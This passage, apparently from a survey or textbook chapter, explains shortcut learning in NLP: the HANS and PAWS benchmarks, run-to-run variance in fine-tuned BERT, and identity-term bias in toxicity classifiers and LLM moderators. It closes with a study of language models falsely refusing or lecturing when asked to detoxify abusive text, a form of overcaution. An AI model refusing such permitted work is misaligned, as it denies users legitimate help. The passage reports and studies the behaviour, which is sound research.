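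The count depends on the method. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found 727 such pairs, perhaps because they handled punctuation or word forms differently. Even this count is less than 0.2% of the training set.

### Three heuristics and thirty templates

An ordinary MNLI test set has too few counterexamples to show whether a model uses the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which tests for three versions of the rule. For each version, the table gives the number of MNLI training pairs that agree and disagree with it, and a HANS pair on which it fails.

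| Heuristic | The model assumes that a premise entails | MNLI pairs for / against | Pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made up of its words | 2,158 / 261 | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | 1,274 / 72 | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | 1,004 / 58 | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

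Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence also has complete lexical overlap, so the counts in each row include those in the rows below it. But McCoy and colleagues kept the three categories separate in HANS, so its lexical-overlap pairs, for instance, never have a hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise.

For each heuristic, they wrote five templates on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. One template has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". A program generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, 30,000 in total, and the premise entails the hypothesis in half of them.

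Two precautions help rule out explanations for a failure other than the heuristics. The vocabulary consists mostly of people and actions that go together in any combination, so a model can't reject a hypothesis because it is absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". The researchers also used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each construction the template needs. Otherwise, a model might fail on "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" because its training data contained "believed" only with a noun as its object, as in "I believed the man".

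HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are often hard to tell apart for these sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge, but a reader would probably assume not. When a model trained on MNLI answers "neutral" or "contradiction", the answer counts as non-entailment.

### What an accuracy of 50% can hide

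Because the two labels are equally common, overall accuracy on HANS (A) is the mean of the accuracy on entailed pairs (A<sub>E</sub>) and on non-entailed pairs (A<sub>N</sub>). A model that guesses at random scores about 50% on both halves. One that always answers "entailment" also averages 50%, with 100% on entailed pairs and 0% on non-entailed pairs. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three models without language-model pretraining (DA, ESIM and SPINN) on MNLI, and the results follow the second pattern. The overall scores in the last column are averages of the six HANS columns.

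| Model | MNLI | Entailed: lexical overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 55% |

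With the six columns as groups, BERT has an average accuracy of 55% and a worst-group accuracy of 4%. Its errors are almost all in one direction.

Many later publications give only the overall score. The two halves can still be recovered if the share of pairs that the model labels as entailed, q, is also known:

$$A_E = A + q - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad A_N = A - q + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, repeated the BERT experiment ten times. Average accuracy was 52%, and BERT labeled 94.7% of pairs as entailed. That works out to about 97% accuracy on the entailed half and 7% on the non-entailed half, so the overall score is near chance because the model nearly always predicts entailment.

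Accuracy also varies a lot between templates for the same heuristic. BERT scored 39% on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs with a conjunction, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% on pairs where the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time but never rejected "The lawyer danced".

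The difficulty of HANS does not fully explain the low scores. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%. Crowdworkers averaged only 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so people do find some of the sentences confusing. But they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they were not drawn to one label.

A lack of grammatical knowledge is also unlikely to explain BERT's failure on swapped subjects and objects. In other tests, pretrained BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had this information but that training on MNLI did not teach it how to apply the information to inference. Pretraining can therefore supply the knowledge a model needs for the minority examples, but the model may still not use it after average-loss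 training.

### One hundred runs of the same model

A single HANS score is weak evidence about a type of model, because the score depends heavily on chance during fine-tuning. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training pairs, so the runs differed only in the initial weights of the small output layer and the order of the pairs.

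On MNLI the runs were nearly identical, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS they were far apart.

| Non-entailed HANS pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all five templates | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Lexical overlap, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
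| Constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

The likely explanation is that many different settings of the weights fit MNLI equally well, and which one a run reaches depends on small accidents. Some of these settings use word order, while others mostly ignore it. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found that the runs that did well on lexical overlap and those that did badly lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

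Suppose two researchers each fine-tune BERT once, in exactly the same way. If scores on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs have a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, the difference between the two researchers' scores has a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2). One of them could easily conclude that a change to the training code had solved the problem when it had no effect. With ten runs each, the standard deviation of the difference in means falls to about 5 points.

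Overall HANS accuracy makes the variation look smaller because these pairs are only a sixth of the dataset. The 50-point gap between the worst and best runs on them changes the overall score by just 8 points. A developer also can't use MNLI accuracy to pick the better runs, because it hardly differs between them.

Training length also affects HANS scores. Tu and colleagues trained BERT for up to 20 passes instead of the usual three and averaged 62.5% on HANS over five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The 22-point gap between BERT and RoBERTa in the first section is too large for chance alone to explain, but differences of a few points between published HANS scores mean little unless the models were trained the same way and each score is an average over many runs.

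### PAWS and the trouble with templates

Word overlap is also a shortcut in paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard training set, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), has about 400,000 pairs. Only around 1,000 of them contain exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Training on QQP therefore does little to teach a model that "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" mean different things.

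Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a test for this from real sentences instead of templates. A program labeled each word or phrase in a sentence by type, such as adjective or place, and then swapped items of the same type. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" A language model chose the most natural result, but only about 3% of the source sentences gave an acceptable one. Annotators corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. The researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed.

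Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so it yields too few paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues added more by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which often changes the word order but not the meaning. PAWS has 108,463 pairs in all. The Quora part is the usual challenge set for models trained on QQP, but it has only 677 test pairs, so a score near 33% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

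BERT trained on QQP scored 90.5% on new QQP pairs and 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS. About 31% of the pairs in that part are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would have scored almost as well. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT reached 85.0% on PAWS and stayed at 90.5% on QQP. A simple model that mostly ignores word order gained only one point from the same pairs, which confirms that PAWS requires information about word order.

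PAWS is harder to learn than HANS. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models directly on similar numbers of examples from each. All the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but they improved slowly on PAWS and barely reached 90% with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have a more complex structure. HANS has the advantage of showing which construction a model gets wrong, while PAWS combines many constructions in one score.

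A model trained on HANS templates can score perfectly on HANS without having learned to draw inferences from sentence structure. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from all 30 templates to MNLI, and BERT's accuracy rounded to 100% in all six parts of HANS. They then left six templates at a time out of training and tested BERT on those six.

Some of what BERT had learned carried over to a template it hadn't trained on, and it scored 100% on swapped subjects and objects. But it also learned new shortcuts. When the only passives in the added pairs were non-entailed, BERT scored 0% on entailed passives, and vice versa. It had apparently learned a single answer for all passive premises. In another test, it always correctly rejected "The senators ran" after "Unless the senators ran", but it accepted "The banker ran" after "Because the banker ran" only 3% of the time.

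A separate dataset of comparisons gave similar results. Its premises are sentences such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", with longer descriptions of the animals, and they are paired with hypotheses in which the animals are swapped. Adding the HANS-like pairs to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on short non-entailed examples from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%.

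For the same reason, the size of HANS is misleading. A thousand sentences from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so the non-entailed half is closer to 15 tests than to 15,000. An improvement on HANS is more convincing if it also appears on PAWS or on templates that the developers did not use.

### Larger and prompted models

Most published HANS results are for BERT, RoBERTa and models of similar size. There is less evidence for large language models, and researchers often report it without separating the two labels.

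In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) studied Llama 2 7B, which is about 60 times as large as the smaller BERT. They fine-tuned one copy to classify MNLI pairs and another to write new ones, then continued training the classifier on up to 73,080 of the new pairs. They expected the synthetic data to strengthen the overlap shortcut, raising accuracy on MNLI and lowering it on HANS.

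Complete overlap occurred in 3.9% of the generated entailments, compared with 1.6% of the original ones. But it also became more common in the other two classes, so it predicted entailment only slightly better, at about 92% instead of 90%.

The effect on HANS was therefore inconsistent. Zhang and Pavlick started from six versions of the classifier, trained on between 0 and 391,722 original pairs. Only the version trained on 20,000 clearly showed the pattern they had predicted. The version trained on all the original data also lost accuracy on HANS, but not steadily. In most cases, further training on original MNLI pairs raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than training on synthetic pairs.

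In one deliberately biased training set, all entailments had complete word overlap and no other pairs did. Fine-tuning on this set pushed accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs toward zero. A pretrained model with 7 billion parameters can therefore learn the shortcut if the fine-tuning data contain no counterexamples.

Prompting avoids fine-tuning on MNLI, but early results on HANS were poor. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a 530-billion-parameter model was near chance when the prompt had no solved examples, but that accuracy rose sharply with more examples. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (2023), He, Wu and colleagues tested five later models, including GPT-3.5, on eight adversarial datasets, among them HANS and PAWS. Prompts with written explanations for the answers improved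 accuracy by more than 6% over the comparison methods. Min and colleagues quote a HANS score of 75% for GPT-3.5 from that paper.

Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs of sentences and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the first entailed the second. It scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. Its overall HANS score is between those of the crowdworkers and the linguists in the original study. Unlike the 530-billion-parameter model, it did no better on HANS with five solved examples in the prompt.

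They did not report scores for the two halves of HANS separately, but even if GPT-4o made no mistakes on the entailed pairs, its overall score of 82% means it was right on at least 64% of the non-entailed ones, far above BERT's 7%.

In a further experiment, the prompt also included a graph of each sentence's meaning. Accuracy on HANS rose to 87%, and GPT-4o answered "no" 1,759 more times. Together, these figures imply that it rejected about 1,630 more of the non-entailed pairs and 130 more of the entailed ones. Without the graphs, it had therefore wrongly accepted at least 1,630 of the 15,000 non-entailed pairs, so its accuracy on them was at most about 89%. Min and colleagues think that the graphs exaggerate small differences between sentences and don't help the model understand them. On MNLI, where more of the pairs differ in wording but not in meaning, the same graphs lowered accuracy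 from 91% to 75%.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and there appear to be no published HANS scores for the leading models of 2026. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested newer language models in November 2026, but used MNLI and ANLI instead of HANS. They suggest word overlap as one possible reason why some hosted models kept much of their accuracy on MNLI after its nouns were removed, but leave the question open. Current models would probably do well on sentences as short as those in HANS, but this is a guess based on their other abilities.

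Even a high score would now be hard to interpret. HANS, its labels and the code that generates it have been public since 2019, so they may be in the pretraining data of recent models. Nobody seems to have measured how much of HANS is in that data. Researchers could search OLMo's public data for the sentences, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did for MNLI and ANLI. For other models, they could fill the templates with new words, which would rule out memorized sentences but not familiarity with the templates. New constructions would be a better test, especially if researchers report the results by label and heuristic. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) already treats the three heuristics as separate tests.

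## When identity terms are taken for toxicity

Toxicity classifiers often give high scores to harmless sentences that mention a minority. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave unreasonably high scores to "I am a gay man". The sentence insults nobody, so the word "gay" is the likely cause. Like the negation shortcut, this one depends on a single word, but its errors affect comments about particular groups of people.

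### Where the association comes from

The training set contained 127,820 comments. Raters marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. "Gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the test set, 9.6% of the comments were toxic. If the training set had a similar share, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing the word is toxic:

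$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{"gay"}) = \frac{P(\text{"gay"} \mid \text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{"gay"})} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

About 370 of the roughly 640 training comments that contain "gay" are toxic. The other 270, the minority examples, are harmless and make up only 0.2% of the training set. A model that treats the word as a sign of toxicity is therefore right about most comments that contain it, and its mistakes on the harmless ones barely raise the average loss.

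The table gives the same calculation for some of the other terms that Dixon and colleagues counted. Their percentages are rounded, so the last column is approximate.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Estimated share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
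| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

"Black" is hardly more common in toxic comments than in others, probably because people also use it to describe the color of things like cars and cats. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so both the word "gay" and the short length of "I am a gay man" are associated with the wrong label.

### Templates and added text

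A few hundred harmless comments are not enough to test each term separately, so Dixon and colleagues used templates to generate 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Harmless templates include "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and toxic ones include "I hate all [term]". Because every term goes into the same templates, a difference in error rates between two terms can only come from the terms themselves.

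To summarize these differences, they compared the false positive rate for each term t, which is the share of harmless sentences that the model flags, with the rate for all sentences together:

$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{t} \left| \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \right|$$

A model that treats all terms alike scores zero. The same sum over false negative rates measures how unevenly the model misses toxic sentences.

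Dixon and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by adding harmless text. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of examples containing it down to the average, separately for short and long texts. They did not need to label the passages, since encyclopedia articles contain almost no abuse, and 99.5% of the 1,000 passages they checked were harmless. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages. They trained each version ten times.

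| Measure | Original data | With random passages | With passages containing the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| False positive equality difference | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| False negative equality difference | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

AUC measures how well a model ranks toxic texts above harmless ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The targeted passages reduced the false positive differences by 29% and hardly changed performance on ordinary comments. The random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the counterexamples and not just from adding more harmless text. But more than two thirds of the original difference remained. The method also needs a list of terms, so it does not help groups that the developers leave out.

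The harm depends on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes every comment scoring above a threshold, its users will find it hard to discuss gay people. If moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and then publish the acceptable ones, harmless comments with the word "gay" may appear sooner than others. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in its use.

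### Three AUC measures

False positive rates depend on the threshold, and different users of a classifier choose different ones. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that don't need a threshold. They start from AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score s than a random harmless one:

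$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x^-) < s(x^+)\big)$$

Here x⁻ is a harmless ("negative") comment and x⁺ is a toxic ("positive") one. For each identity, Borkan and colleagues divide the test data into comments that mention it (the subgroup) and all others (the background). They choose the two comments from different parts of the data.

| Measure | Harmless comment from | Toxic comment from | Error that a low value reveals |
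|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The model confuses toxic and harmless comments about this identity |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Subgroup | Background | Harmless comments about this identity score too high, which leads to false positives |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Background | Subgroup | Toxic comments about this identity score too low, which leads to false negatives |

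BPSN AUC is designed to detect when a model gives harmless sentences like "I am a gay man" high toxicity scores, an error that subgroup AUC can miss completely. In one simulation, Borkan and colleagues gave all comments about an identity much higher scores than the rest. Subgroup AUC was still 1.0 because the order within the subgroup stayed correct, and BNSP AUC was also 1.0. But BPSN AUC fell to 0.76 because many harmless comments about the identity scored higher than toxic comments about other things. When they shifted the subgroup's scores down instead, BNSP AUC fell to 0.77 and the other two stayed at 1.0.

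A smaller shift can escape all three measures if harmless comments still score below toxic ones. For such cases, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap, which compares comments with the same label:

$$\text{AEG} = \tfrac{1}{2} - P\big(s(\text{background}) > s(\text{subgroup})\big)$$

The gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither side tends to score higher. In a simulation of a small upward shift, BPSN AUC was 0.99, but the gap was 0.42. Whether such a shift matters depends on the use, since a single threshold could still separate the two classes.

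Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare two versions of Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. The developers trained the later version with additional harmless text, following Dixon and colleagues. On template sentences, the first version had low BPSN AUC for "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian", but fairly high subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC for all terms. It could therefore recognize abuse of gay people but also scored harmless mentions of them too high. The later version had less of this bias, but some remained.

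They also tested both versions on real comments and found more bias than they had with the templates. On comments under 100 characters, the later version did better for most identities. The exceptions included "black" and "asian", for which the developers had added no text. On comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. Adding counterexamples seems to have helped mainly with the terms and text lengths the developers had balanced.

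### CivilComments and its sixteen groups

The real comments in that experiment became the CivilComments dataset. It contains about 1.8 million comments on online articles, and crowdworkers marked which identities are mentioned in 450,000 of them. Their labels cover phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity terms would miss. Overall, 8% of the comments are toxic, compared with 14% of those that mention women, 21% of those that mention transgender people and 28% of those that mention gay people.

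Most research on worst-group accuracy uses a smaller version, CivilComments-WILDS, which Koh and colleagues prepared. It has 269,038 training comments, 45,180 validation comments and 133,782 test comments, and all comments on the same article are in the same split. At least ten crowdworkers judged the toxicity of each comment, and the majority decided the label. The eight identities are male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. Pairing each identity with each of the two labels gives the sixteen groups. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and comments that mention none of the eight belong to no group.

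Koh and colleagues replaced the AUC measures with worst-group accuracy, partly for simplicity. They also point out that subgroup AUC can be misleading because it assumes the classifier can use a separate threshold for each identity.

The baseline is DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. With average-loss training, it reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group. The low score is mainly due to missed toxic comments. The model generally did worse on toxic comments than on harmless ones, and it recognized only 57.4% of toxic comments that mention other religions, for example. About 11% of the training comments are toxic, so training on the average loss favors predicting "non-toxic" in uncertain cases.

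Koh and colleagues then trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, without using the identity labels. This raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered average accuracy to 89.8%. Much of the gap on CivilComments therefore arises because toxic comments are rare, and a method can close part of it without weakening the link between identity terms and toxicity. Worst-group accuracy alone does not show whether a model flags too many harmless comments or misses too many toxic ones.

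The accuracies for individual groups are more informative. The next table shows them for a model trained to minimize the larger of two losses, one on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic comments. This model performed about as well as the class-balanced model. The shares of toxic comments were calculated from the published group sizes.

| Identity mentioned | Test comments | Share toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
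|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4,872 | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 7,969 | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 4,426 | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 6,982 | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 14,295 | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 3,500 | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 16,449 | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 13,361 | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The more often comments about an identity are toxic, the more often the model flags the harmless ones. It flags 28% of harmless comments that mention Black people, but only 7% of those that mention Christians. It also tends to miss fewer toxic comments about identities that have a higher share of toxic comments, as one would expect if each identity term moves the score toward the label that comments containing it usually have. Comments about white people fit this explanation too, so the shortcut isn't limited to minorities.

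Another possible explanation is that comments about race are harder to judge, or that the crowdworkers disagreed about them more often. Training a model only on comments about a single identity and measuring its accuracy would be one way to check. Koh and colleagues considered this infeasible because comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data. They also trained models on four groups, defined by the label and whether the comment mentions Black people. Four methods that used these groups reached between 65.6% and 70.0% accuracy on the worst of the sixteen groups. Accuracy improved slightly on the groups that mention Black people but fell on some others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ identities.

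### Four groups or sixteen

Many papers instead use the four-group version of CivilComments, which records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) gives the group sizes in the training set.

| Group | Training comments | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% |
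| Non-toxic, identity | 90,337 | 33.6% |
| Toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% |
| Toxic, identity | 17,784 | 6.6% |

Scores on the two versions are not comparable, even though the comments and their toxicity labels are the same. Merging the identities hides differences in accuracy between them. In the results of Koh and colleagues above, accuracy on non-toxic comments is lowest, at 72.2%, for those that mention Black people. The average over all eight identities is about 86%, counting each comment once for every identity it mentions. A model could wrongly flag more than a quarter of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and still do well on the merged group, because far more comments mention men, women and Christians.

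In the comparison by LaBonte and colleagues, group DRO has a worst-group accuracy of 80.4% on the four groups, while none of the baselines that Koh and colleagues tabulate exceeds 70.0% on the sixteen. The grouping could account for much of this ten-point difference, and LaBonte and colleagues left out the scores of two other methods for this reason. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) adds a separate four-group experiment to compare its method fairly with a strong form of group DRO.

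Other variants share the dataset's name. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) uses four groups based only on whether a comment mentions Black identity. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) trains on those four groups but reports the worst accuracy among all sixteen. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) adds groups for pairs of identities, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians, which makes 72 groups. Worst-group accuracy fell for every method on this finer division, including group DRO, which had used the identity labels in training. Some of the fall may be due to chance, since the groups for pairs are smaller and more numerous.

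### When the labels are wrong

Worst-group accuracy treats annotators' labels as correct, but annotators make systematic mistakes. They may mistake a dialect they don't speak for rudeness, or label a slur as abuse when members of the targeted group use it among themselves. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) cites several studies in which classifiers linked such language to toxicity, including *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019), a standard reference for the problem in African American English.

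Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comments in some dialect, 900 harmless and 100 abusive. The annotators label the abusive ones correctly but also mark 180 of the harmless ones as toxic, so 280 comments are labeled toxic and 720 non-toxic. The table compares a classifier that copies the annotators with one that judges every comment correctly.

| Classifier | Measured accuracy, labeled non-toxic | Measured accuracy, labeled toxic | Harmless comments it flags |
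|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the annotators | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Always right | 100% | 36% | 0% |

The biased classifier has perfect worst-group accuracy, and the correct one scores very poorly. Group DRO would also favor the biased classifier during training. If a model began to classify comments in the dialect correctly, its loss on those labeled toxic would rise, and group DRO would give that group more weight until the model reproduced the annotators' mistake. With average-loss training, 180 wrong labels among the 269,038 training comments of CivilComments would have little influence unless the dialect was easy to recognize. Group-robust training can therefore reproduce a labeling error more closely than ordinary training, and this would count as an improvement on a test set labeled by the same annotators.

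Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures require reliable labels. Template sentences meet this condition because researchers decide in advance which ones are toxic, but they don't resemble real comments. Majority votes of ten or more people remove careless errors but not beliefs that most annotators share. Researchers also can't use CivilComments to test whether a classifier treats speakers of a dialect fairly, because its identity labels describe whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it.

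### GPT-4o and harmless comments

Jigsaw is retiring Perspective API, and many platforms now use language models as moderators. These models usually follow a written policy instead of learning from labeled comments, so a false positive can have several causes. The model may flag a comment because it contains an identity term, because it contains an offensive word in a harmless sentence, or because the policy itself forbids it. Group-robust training on identity groups addresses only the first cause. To tell the causes apart, researchers need to change one part of the text or instructions and keep everything else the same.

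Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, first examined the role of offensive words. They collected comments that annotators had considered harmless from three datasets, CivilComments, SBIC and IsHate. GPT-4o mini sorted the comments by whether they contained an insult, slur or profanity. GPT-4o then judged each comment twice, once by answering yes or no to whether it was toxic and once by rating it from 1 to 5. The table shows how many harmless comments GPT-4o flagged.

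| Dataset | Offensive word | Harmless comments | Flagged, yes or no | Flagged, rating of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | yes | 1,381 | 674 (49%) | 241 (17%) |
| CivilComments | no | 28,619 | 1,589 (6%) | 261 (1%) |
| SBIC | yes | 6,462 | 2,315 (36%) | 1,165 (18%) |
| SBIC | no | 23,457 | 1,686 (7%) | 556 (2%) |
| IsHate | yes | 4,264 | 3,122 (73%) | 2,418 (57%) |
| IsHate | no | 13,605 | 1,080 (8%) | 412 (3%) |

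With the yes-or-no question on CivilComments, an offensive word made a false positive about nine times as likely. But few harmless comments contain such a word, so 70% of the false positives had none. Wang and colleagues describe this share as roughly half, though in the table it ranges from 15% for IsHate with the rating to the 70% above, so it depends heavily on the data and the threshold.

Some of these errors may really be disagreements with the annotators. GPT-4 Turbo flagged the supposedly harmless comment "Silence would suit you better", which many people would find rude. The experiment also gives no direct evidence about identity terms, because Wang and colleagues did not separate comments that mention an identity from those that don't.

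Another of their experiments comes closer. They put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless CivilComments comments and changed only the stated topic and speaker. With a neutral introduction ("In a discussion about something, someone commented"), GPT-3.5 flagged 0.98% of the comments. It flagged 1.36% when the speaker was a Democrat discussing politics and 2.14% when the speaker was a Republican. The three rates were 5.56%, 5.74% and 6.62% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.60%, 0.60% and 0.76% for GPT-4. The comments were identical, so the introductions must have caused the differences. For GPT-4, the Republican introduction added only eight flagged comments in 5,000. Wang and colleagues did not try introductions that name a race or religion.

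They also asked three models to imagine who might have written each comment and in what situation. GPT-4 Turbo's scenarios leaned toward politics and conspiracy theories more strongly for comments it had wrongly flagged than for comments it had passed. This difference was smaller for GPT-3.5, although it flagged more harmless comments. Wang and colleagues conclude that a lower error rate does not necessarily mean weaker bias. This warning is useful, but an imagined scenario doesn't explain a model's earlier decision, and GPT-4's rates changed less than GPT-3.5's in the experiment with introductions.

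### Reclaimed slurs and the written policy

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test because the offensive word stays the same while its meaning changes. Chance and Chang tested eight systems on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs aimed at Black people, women and gay men. At least five members of the targeted group had judged each post. Four of the systems were general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. The other four, Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, were built for moderation. The task was to classify each use of a slur as reclaimed or derogatory. If a system could only mark a text as harmful or safe, Chance and Chang counted "harmful" as derogatory.

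Over all posts, the systems' agreement with the community's majority judgment ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 in Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for the slur against women. For the slur against Black people, it was negative for nearly every system, and the best result was 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems were more accurate than that, and only with additional instructions. WildGuard marked every reclaimed post as harmful.

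The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group in question, but the basic prompt did not mention this. WildGuard is meant for screening requests to chatbots, not posts. With 100 posts per slur, kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the ranking of individual systems is uncertain. None of the systems is among the strongest models of 2026.

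The written policies explain only some of the errors. ShieldGemma's policy on hate speech mentions racial slurs, so applying it literally might lead the model to flag a reclaimed one. LlamaGuard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people for characteristics such as race. Reclaimed use does not fit that definition, but LlamaGuard 3 still flagged it often, especially for the slurs against Black people and gay men. The presence of a slur seems to have influenced its output more than the policy did.

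Chance and Chang then tested the same posts with different instructions. For ShieldGemma, they added the instruction that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. The model's average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model became more lenient in general and only slightly better at telling the two uses apart. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, still rose from 0.45 to 0.64 for finding reclaimed uses.

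Most of the other systems were given definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use and told to assume that the author belonged to the group. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and for WildChat, another general-purpose model. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard were left out because their output formats don't change with the prompt. A better policy can therefore correct some errors without retraining, but the model still has to recognize how a word is being used.

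### Refusing to rewrite abuse

Language models can also help with moderation by rewriting abusive text in polite language, a task called detoxification. The input is toxic by design, so a refusal is a different error from flagging a harmless comment. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to detoxify about 47,000 toxic English texts from three datasets while keeping each text's meaning. Another model, Phi-4, checked the answers and counted moral lectures as refusals, even if the answer also included a rewrite.

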